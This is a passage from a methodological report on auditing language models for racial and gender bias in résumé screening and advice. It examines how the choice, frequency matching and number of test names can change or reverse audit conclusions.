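| White men, equal frequency | 1,803,970 | 2,358 | 0.98 |
| White women, proportional | 10,097,111 | 6,137 | 1.09 |
| White men, proportional | 10,134,390 | 10,707 | 0.99 |

The lists are well balanced on distinctiveness, but their frequency is balanced only for men. The "equal" White women's names are 3.7 times as frequent as the Black women's names, and the "proportional" ones are 20 times as frequent instead of 5.5. Between the "equal" lists, the standardized difference in log count is 0.03 for men and 1.1 for women, and the usual limit is 0.1.

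This happened because Wilson and Caliskan matched every list, including the White women's, to the frequencies of the Black men's names. Katie occurs almost exactly as often as Abdul, Daisy as often as Ahmad, and Christy as often as Jamal, and 19 of the 20 White women's names are within 4 percent of a Black man's name in frequency. They intended the Black women's names to be about as frequent as the men's too, but most are much rarer. The White women's names are therefore matched to the Black men's names rather than to the Black women's.

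The race tests combined men and women, which reduces the frequency imbalance. Across all 40 names per race, the median White name is 8 times as frequent as the median Black name in the "proportional" comparison and 1.5 times as frequent in the "equal" one. The imbalance is therefore considerably smaller in the "equal" comparison, but it remains.

A designer could fix this by matching Black women's names directly with White women's names, but Wilson and Caliskan's lists have too few suitable White names. With a maximum frequency ratio of 1.5, at most 12 of the 20 Black women's names can have a partner from either White women's list, even if the designer keeps awkward names like Kenya. Demetria, Latasha, Latrice and Latisha are each less than half as frequent as the rarest White woman's name on the lists. The designer would need to search the rest of the database for rarer White names or use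 fewer Black ones.

The lists also contain unsuitable names that frequency matching cannot detect. Elmer, a man's name, is on the White women's list as the counterpart of Tyrone. Reading each list aloud before running the audit would have caught this error. May and Jackson are also included, even though their text counts are ambiguous.

Even pairs with similar first-name counts can be poorly matched as full names. Keisha and Tamika have close partners on the "equal" White women's list:

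| Name | Count, first name | Count, with "Williams" |
|---|---|---|
| Keisha | 411,980 | 1,029 |
| Aileen | 499,873 | 148 |
| Tamika | 170,511 | 1,749 |
| Rebeca | 158,389 | 24 |

Two pairs of names would pass the limit of 1.5 on first names but fail it on full names. Aileen is about 1.2 times as frequent as Keisha, but Keisha Williams is 7 times as frequent as Aileen Williams. Tamika and Rebeca differ in frequency by 8 percent, but Tamika Williams is 73 times as frequent as Rebeca Williams, presumably because Rebeca is the Spanish spelling and few people with that name have the surname Williams.

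In these two pairs, the Black full name is more familiar. Across all the women's names, though, the median full name is about four times as frequent on the White list as on the Black list. Nobody knows whether a model's response depends more on the first name or the full name, so a careful designer would set a limit on both.

### What the reversal shows

The result of this audit depended on which White names Wilson and Caliskan used. Both tests used the same models, résumés, job descriptions and Black names, but the two lists of White names had only Courtney in common. An auditor using only one list could have reported either strong discrimination against Black applicants or a moderate preference for them, depending on the list.

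Wilson and Caliskan attribute the change to frequency. Frequency may well have contributed, but replacing 39 names changed other things too. White men's names as rare as Darnell or Cedric are often unusual in some other way. Half of the 20 men's names on the "equal" list are usually nicknames, including Timmy, Scotty, Donny and Bennie, compared with about a quarter on the more frequent list. Several others are old-fashioned, like Wilbert and Sylvester, or have a less common spelling, like Mathew. The women's list also includes old-fashioned names, such as Ethel and Mildred. If a model scores Timmy Williams as a poor match for a chief executive's job, the nickname may be the reason.

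Simonsohn's suggestion of Bubba as a comparison for Jamal had the same problem. A large group's ordinary names are too frequent to match names from a small group, and the rare names that remain tend to be odd. Designers who match on frequency therefore need to check nicknames, spelling and apparent age separately.

Rarity alone also cannot explain the first result. White men's names beat Black men's names in every test, but White women's names beat Black women's names in only 48.1 percent of tests, even though the frequency gap was larger for women (White names were 20 times as frequent as Black names, compared with 5.5 times for men). Black women's names also beat Black men's names in two-thirds of tests despite being much rarer.

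The list of Black men's names evidently did badly. The combination of race and gender may be the reason, as Wilson and Caliskan conclude. The list also includes Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, so part of the penalty could be a response to names that sound Muslim or foreign. Counting how often each name made the top 10 percent would help separate these explanations.

The second test does not show that the models favor Black applicants either. The models favored Black names in about half of the tests, but the White list had an unusual number of nicknames, and a quarter of the tests showed no significant difference. Wilson and Caliskan's plots of average similarity show a significant advantage for Black names in only three of the nine occupations. The remaining imbalance in frequency adds to the uncertainty, because a better match would have increased the Black names' lead if models penalize rare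 names and reduced it if models favor them.

A more direct test of frequency would compare the frequent White names with the rarer White names, because race cannot explain a difference between two White lists. The models mostly ranked the same Black names below the frequent White names and above the rarer ones, which suggests that they also ranked the frequent White names above the rarer White names. Wilson and Caliskan have released their data and code, so other researchers could run this comparison without collecting new data. Ideally they would first remove Elmer and the nicknames, because otherwise they would again be testing several differences at once.

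### How the result has traveled

Most readers will have seen only the first result. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) summarized the study for the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization, in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. They repeat the figures of 85.1 and 8.6 percent and call the findings clear evidence of significant discrimination. They describe the population-proportional names but don't mention the equal-frequency names or the reversal. They also repeat the claim that the Black women's names were about as frequent as the Black men's, which the published counts contradict.

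The omission matters because the article recommends that lawmakers require audits of hiring software. If changing the names can reverse the result, a company facing an audit could look for a list of names that makes its software appear fair. A rule requiring audits would also need to specify how auditors choose the names.

Academic papers also report only part of the study's results. Keita and colleagues cite its finding that the models favored women's names in 11.1 percent of cases but omit both race results.

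No later study appears to have repeated the comparison of the two lists. The closest is *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested four other embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. It used 100 first names per group and kept the surname Williams. The models again selected groups unequally, but the group favored most often differed between models. White women most often ranked highest in Cohere's model (48 percent of the time, against 4 percent for Black men), and White men did in Mistral's (73 percent, against 5 percent for White women).

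When Seshadri and colleagues tested each job posting separately, an average of 3.7 percent had a significantly uneven selection. When they pooled the postings for each occupation, the figure rose to 30.7 percent, which they attribute mainly to the test's greater sensitivity. Wilson and Caliskan's 27 tests were also at the occupation level, so their high rate of significant results partly reflects the amount of data in each test.

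Seshadri and colleagues added a control that Wilson and Caliskan lacked, and it is the most useful part of the later study for a designer. They replaced names with others from the same race and gender, matched by how often they occur in the Pile. They then counted how many of the top résumés for a job fell out of the top group after the swap. Changing the race or gender of the name pushed out nearly half of the top five on average, and changing the name within the same race and gender had about the same effect.

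The models may still be biased. The measure counts résumés that drop out but does not record which group benefits, so random reshuffling and a consistent preference for one group can look alike. Comparing two frequency-matched White lists does give the auditor a baseline. If they differ as much as a White list and a Black list do, the auditor has little reason to attribute the White-Black difference to race.

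Another approach is to test directly whether a name's frequency predicts how often a model picks it. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) does this for 352 names from mainland China and Taiwan, using their frequency in Common Crawl, and finds no significant relationship for most models. With that many names, a correlation just above 0.1 would be significant before correcting for the number of tests, so a strong effect of frequency is unlikely in those models. But the result may not hold for American names, and a correlation across all names could miss a penalty that affects only the rarest.

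## Model audits with different name lists: how many names are enough?

Matching two lists on frequency removes one difference between them, but each name can still affect a model's scores in its own way. A model may score Darnell higher than Cedric for no identifiable reason. The names in an audit are a sample of all the names that signal the same group, so another sample would give a somewhat different result.

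Running more prompts does not remove this uncertainty. Suppose an auditor uses K names per group, and the names within a group differ in their true average scores by a standard deviation of s. The average of K names then has a standard error of s/√K, and the difference between two such averages has

standard error ≥ s × √(2/K)

The model's answers also vary from prompt to prompt. If that variation has a standard deviation of e, and the auditor collects n answers per name, the full formula is

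standard error = √(2s²/K + 2e²/(K × n))

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the first does not change. With s = 3 points, e = 10 points, five names per group and 100 answers per name, the standard error is 2.0 points. Collecting 10,000 answers per name lowers it only to 1.9. Spreading the original 500 answers per group over 20 names lowers it to 1.1.

The next table gives the lowest possible standard error when s is 3 points. With few names, the auditor also estimates s poorly, so a gap must be well over twice the standard error to be statistically significant.

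| Names per group | Lowest possible standard error | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

With one name per group, an auditor cannot estimate s or distinguish the effect of that name from the effect of the group. Young and Matthews (2026) make this point about earlier audits in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They used two names per group, which is better but still leaves a standard error at least as large as s.

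If the auditor matches names in pairs and the two names in a pair tend to get similar scores, subtracting one score from the other cancels part of the variation. A correlation of 0.5 between paired scores reduces the standard error by about 30 percent, as much as doubling the number of names. But the formula accounts only for random differences between names, not for a difference in rarity between whole lists.

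### Measuring how much individual names matter

Auditors can estimate s with random name effects, which are an extra term in the regression:

score = a + b × (1 if the name is Black, 0 if White) + name effect + résumé effect + error

The regression treats the name effects as random draws with mean zero and standard deviation s. It estimates s from the differences between names in the same group and widens the margin of error around b to match. It could not estimate b if every name had its own fixed coefficient. Each name belongs to only one group, so adding a point to the coefficient of every Black name and subtracting a point from b would fit the data equally well.

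Five names per group are too few to estimate s precisely. Even with unlimited prompts, an estimate of 3 points from two groups of five names would be compatible with a true value from 2.0 to 5.7 points.

A leave-one-name-out check is simpler. The auditor drops each name in turn and recalculates the gap. Suppose five Black names score 70, 71, 72, 73 and 84, and the White names average 74. The two groups are tied at 74, but dropping the top-scoring name lowers the Black average to 71.5, which is 2.5 points below the White average. The check is good at detecting the effect of a single odd name, but poor at detecting the effect of a trait that most of the list shares. If all five Black names are rare, dropping one leaves four rare names and nearly the same gap.

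### The conflicting hiring audits of 2024

Two audits from 2024 seem to disagree about which applicants language models favor. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked five models to write an email telling a job applicant the outcome of their application. The prompts gave a first name and sometimes a job title or a one-line statement of the applicant's qualifications, but they didn't include a résumé or specify the outcome. The study used 300 names, 50 for each combination of gender and group (White, Black or Hispanic). For each group, An and colleagues chose the names with the highest share of people in that group, from those that appear more than 1,000 times in Rosenman and colleagues' voter dictionary.

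In the seven job settings given to all five models, acceptance rates for the six groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points within each model. Hispanic men had the lowest rate in three models. Black women's rate was significantly above average in three models, and White men's in two.

Nghiem and colleagues found a much stronger preference for White names when they asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to pick one candidate from a list. When the list had one man and one woman from each of four racial groups, GPT-3.5 picked White women most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26.

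The results reversed in their other task, which used the same names, so the choice of names cannot explain the reversal. The models read a biography and recommended a salary, and both recommended significantly higher salaries for Black men than for White men in 16 of 28 occupations. GPT-3.5 recommended lower salaries for Black men in one occupation and Llama 3 in two. For White women, the group they favored in hiring, the models recommended lower salaries than for White men, GPT-3.5 in 19 occupations and Llama 3 in 16.

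The difference in name lists probably explains little of the disagreement between the two audits. All 40 Black men's names and 21 of the 40 White men's names in Nghiem and colleagues' audit are also on An and colleagues' list. Both audits tested GPT-3.5. In An and colleagues' email task, the model accepted 25.1 percent of White men and 25.3 percent of Black men. When Nghiem and colleagues had it choose among four men of different races, it picked the White name most often in 30 of the 38 occupations with a significant result, and the Black name most often in one.

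In a forced choice, a model may pick one name nearly every time because of a very slight preference that would barely change a salary or an acceptance rate. Nghiem and colleagues' salary regression allows for differences between biographies but not between names, so its significance tests apply only to the 320 names in the study, not to similar names in general.

### Three name lists, one set of prompts

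Running several name lists through the same models and prompts tests directly whether the choice of list matters. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, did this with names from three databases: Rosenman and colleagues' voter dictionary, Tzioumis's mortgage list, and Elder and Hayes's survey ratings. From each database they took the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race (Black or White) and gender. They put the name in a note before the user's question, as if a chatbot had remembered it from an earlier conversation. They tested GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B on requests for advice about health, the law or what salary to ask for.

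For every question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much a cue shifted the model's average answer from its average without any cue. The shifts from different name lists correlated at about 0.99, although the lists shared few names. The correlation was lower, about 0.84, between names and an explicit statement of race, and averaged about 0.7 between earlier chat messages and the other cues. It was lowest, about 0.49, between questions rewritten in African American English and the other cues.

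The three lists could give different racial gaps despite the correlation of 0.99. The shifts from Black names and those from White names also correlated at about 0.99, so the figure mostly reflects the effect of adding any name at all. A correlation also ignores constant differences. Suppose adding a name raises the chance of a "yes" by 2 points on one question, 20 on another and 40 on a third, except that with one list's Black names the chance is 3 points lower on every question. Only that list would show a racial gap, but its shifts would still correlate perfectly with those from the other lists.

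The gaps themselves were small, and most of the results for names in Tonneau and colleagues' chart lie close to equal treatment. Results differed more between kinds of cue. By their count, two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with margins of error that did not overlap, in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. In one of the eight, legal advice from Llama, one of the two gaps was practically zero. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32.4 percent of the time. Results from name lists rarely differed from the majority, but name lists made up three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison, so they helped determine what the majority was.

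The two lists from population records contain many rare names for both races. The voter list includes the Black names Tkeyah and Jadarius and the White names Yitzchok, Aoife and Kinsleigh. The mortgage list of White men's names includes Shlomo, Stavros and Micahel, which is probably a misspelling of Michael. The survey list has more ordinary White names, such as Adam and Karen, but its Black names include Leonel, Mayra and Noemi, which An and colleagues used as Hispanic names.

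Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to infer each user's race. GPT-5.2 classified the user as Black in 35.6 percent of prompts with Black names from the voter list, but only 11.9 percent with the mortgage list and 8.6 percent with the survey list. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, the figure was 99.3 percent. If a model responds only to the race it infers, the voter list would produce a racial gap about four times as large as the survey list would. But these answers are an imperfect guide to what affects a model. OLMo2 never inferred that a user was Black from African American English, yet its advice changed more with dialect than the other two models' advice did.

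### Five names per group

Two other audits from 2026 used only five names for each combination of race and gender. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested three Anthropic models and Llama 3.1 8B on invented job applicants, loan applicants and patients. Its 30 full names cover White, Black and Hispanic men and women. Most of the White and Black first names come from the Boston and Chicago experiment. Men and women of the same group share surnames, as in Greg Walsh and Emily Walsh, so that surnames do not affect comparisons by gender.

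Morla and colleagues recorded 7,909 decisions and tested 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt style. Four combinations showed a significant difference between groups after correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, and White men had the lowest average score in each. The gap between the highest and lowest groups ranged from 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. In one of the four combinations, Claude Sonnet advanced 50 percent of applications with White men's names and 64.6 percent of those with Black women's names.

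Differences between individual names could produce gaps of this size. With six groups of five names and no group effect, the expected distance between the highest and lowest group averages is 2.53 × s/√5, or about 1.13 times s, where s is the standard deviation between names within a group. An s of 1.3 to 2.4 points would therefore be enough. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that with five names per group they cannot separate an effect of the names from an effect of the group.

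They did find the same tendency in 12 new applicant profiles for hiring, where White men again came last overall. But the new profiles used the same names, so this replication makes a quirk of the profiles a less likely explanation, but not a quirk of the names.

Morla and colleagues' leave-one-name-out check measures how much each name affects the average gap between the highest and lowest of a profile's six scores. Dropping one name changed this average by at most 3.29 points in hiring, where Allison Schroeder was the most influential name, and by at most 0.42 points elsewhere. The check does not show how much White men's low scores depend on any one name. In a more informative test, they removed both Schroeders because ten volunteers had rated Geoffrey Schroeder the hardest of the 30 names to pronounce. White men still scored lowest in three of the four significant results.

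The volunteers also rated the Black names as less familiar (3.0 out of 5 on average) than the White and Hispanic ones (3.95). A penalty on unfamiliar names would have lowered Black applicants' scores, so it cannot explain why White men came last, and it could have made White men's disadvantage look smaller.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reused 12 of these profiles in each domain with different names and five newer models. Two of the models were open (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three were commercial (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). The 40 name pairs came from Elder and Hayes's database, with five for each gender in each of four racial groups. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision and ranked applications in sets of four. The audit used 40,726 requests.

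None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, applications with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than those with White names (margin of error 0.002 to 0.092). The difference in yes-or-no decisions was −0.2 percentage points (margin of error −0.5 to 0.2).

These results largely rule out a strong response to the names on the list. Vohra and Ravikiran included random name effects and estimated that the standard deviation of these effects was about 0.005 rating points, or 0.004 times the standard deviation of the ratings. If that estimate is accurate, ten Black and ten White names are plenty.

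The true value could be larger, though. Each name received only 60 hiring ratings, 12 from each of five models. Judging from the published standard error, chance alone would move a name's average by about 0.05 points. That noise could hide real differences between names with a standard deviation of up to roughly 0.045 points. If the differences were that large, the margin of error around the rating difference would run from about −0.01 to 0.11. Vohra and Ravikiran could still conclude that any effect is small, but they could no longer exclude the 0.09-point advantage for Black applicants that an earlier audit of charitable aid had found.

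Their most precise ranking result comes from a regression with no term for names. When they added more data, their earlier regression attributed much of the variation to the names and gave a very wide margin of error. They replaced it with a simpler one that treats each set of four applications as a unit. It gave a difference of 0.008 rank positions, with a margin of error from −0.044 to 0.060. That margin describes how these particular names fared and does not include the uncertainty from which names were chosen.

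Leaving out any one name changed none of the main comparisons by more than 0.02. The rating difference in hiring is only 0.047 points, so a single name could account for almost half of it, though a change of 0.02 is negligible for most purposes.

Vohra and Ravikiran do not report matching the names on frequency, so a penalty on rare names could be hiding a preference for Black applicants. They also did not measure whether the models associated the names with the intended groups. Tonneau and colleagues' results for names from the same database suggest that this association can be weak, although they tested other models and a longer list.

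In one of their additional tests, they gave each application only some of the names to save requests, and the schedule happened to pair Black names with weaker applications. In the original test, the applications now given Black names had averaged 2.96, and those now given White names had averaged 3.39. This accidental gap was nine times as large as the difference they were trying to measure, and it disappeared when they compared names on the same applications. A designer can avoid the problem by using every name with every résumé, or by giving each résumé the same number of names from every group.

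### What the name lists can and cannot explain

None of these five audits reports matching names on corpus frequency, although two set a minimum number of appearances in population records.

| Audit | Source of names | Names per race and gender | How they chose distinctive names | Frequency control | Surname | Analysis of individual names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Voter files | 50 | Highest group shares | More than 1,000 appearances | No | None reported |
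| Nghiem and colleagues | Voter files, some mortgage data | 40 | Random choice above a group-share threshold | Minimum count | No | None reported |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Voter files, mortgage data and survey ratings | 50 from each source | Strongest association in each source | None reported | No | Comparison of whole lists |
| Morla and colleagues | Mostly earlier audits | 5 | Reused names, then checked them with people and models | None; raters judged familiarity | Yes | Leave-one-name-out |
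| Vohra and Ravikiran | Survey ratings | 5 | Reused an earlier audit's selection | None reported | Probably, since they describe name pairs | Random name effects, leave-one-name-out |

The two audits with five names per group used some of the same applicant profiles, but only one found significant differences in hiring. Their different name lists could explain part of this, but the models, prompts and scoring scales also differed. The gaps were also fairly close in size. The 0.047-point difference is about 1.2 percent of the length of a scale from 1 to 5, while Morla and colleagues' gaps are 1.4 to 2.7 percent of the length of theirs. Their gaps are also between the highest and lowest of six groups, which makes them larger by chance. In the significant or near-significant hiring ratings, neither audit found that Black names did worse than White names overall, though one near-significant result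 in Morla and colleagues' audit put Black men last.

The change from a strong preference for White names in 2024 to small or absent gaps in 2026 is harder to attribute to names, because the newer audits also tested newer models and used a different format. Nghiem and colleagues forced the models to choose one candidate, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested ranked four applications equal every time when they were identical except for names of different races, and also when they differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. A model that would have picked the White name when forced to choose could therefore have shown no preference when ties were allowed.

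The order of candidates also matters. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of applications of varying quality, the first one listed gained 0.11 positions, about twice the largest difference between demographic groups. The margins of error are too wide to establish that position matters more than race or gender, but an audit that always listed the White candidate first could mistake an effect of position for an effect of race.

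Wilson and Caliskan's result, which reversed when only the White names changed, is still the strongest evidence that a name list can change a conclusion. Tonneau and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could calculate the racial gap for each of the three lists and test whether the gaps differ.

### Choosing the number of names

To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap, an auditor needs roughly

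names per group = 16 × (s / gap)²

assuming enough prompts for each name that the noise from individual answers is negligible. If s is 3 points, a gap of 2 points requires 36 names per group and a gap of 1 point requires 144. If s is 1 point, 16 names are enough to detect a gap of 1 point. The formula is too optimistic when it gives fewer than about ten names, because s is then too uncertain.

The number of names needed therefore depends on s, which varies with the model, task and scale. A pilot with 20 names per group is a reasonable start. If the pilot's estimate of s is 3 points, the true value is probably between 2.5 and 3.9. The auditor can then use this range to decide how many names to add.

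Adding names can weaken an audit when a database has few good ones. Elder and Hayes's ratings include only about 60 distinctively Black men's names, so Tonneau and colleagues had to use most of them to reach 50, including Leonel and Vernon. Such weakly distinctive names can shrink the measured gap by more than the longer list improves its precision. When suitable names run out, matching the chosen names more closely on frequency, apparent age and spelling may reduce the standard error more than adding names would.
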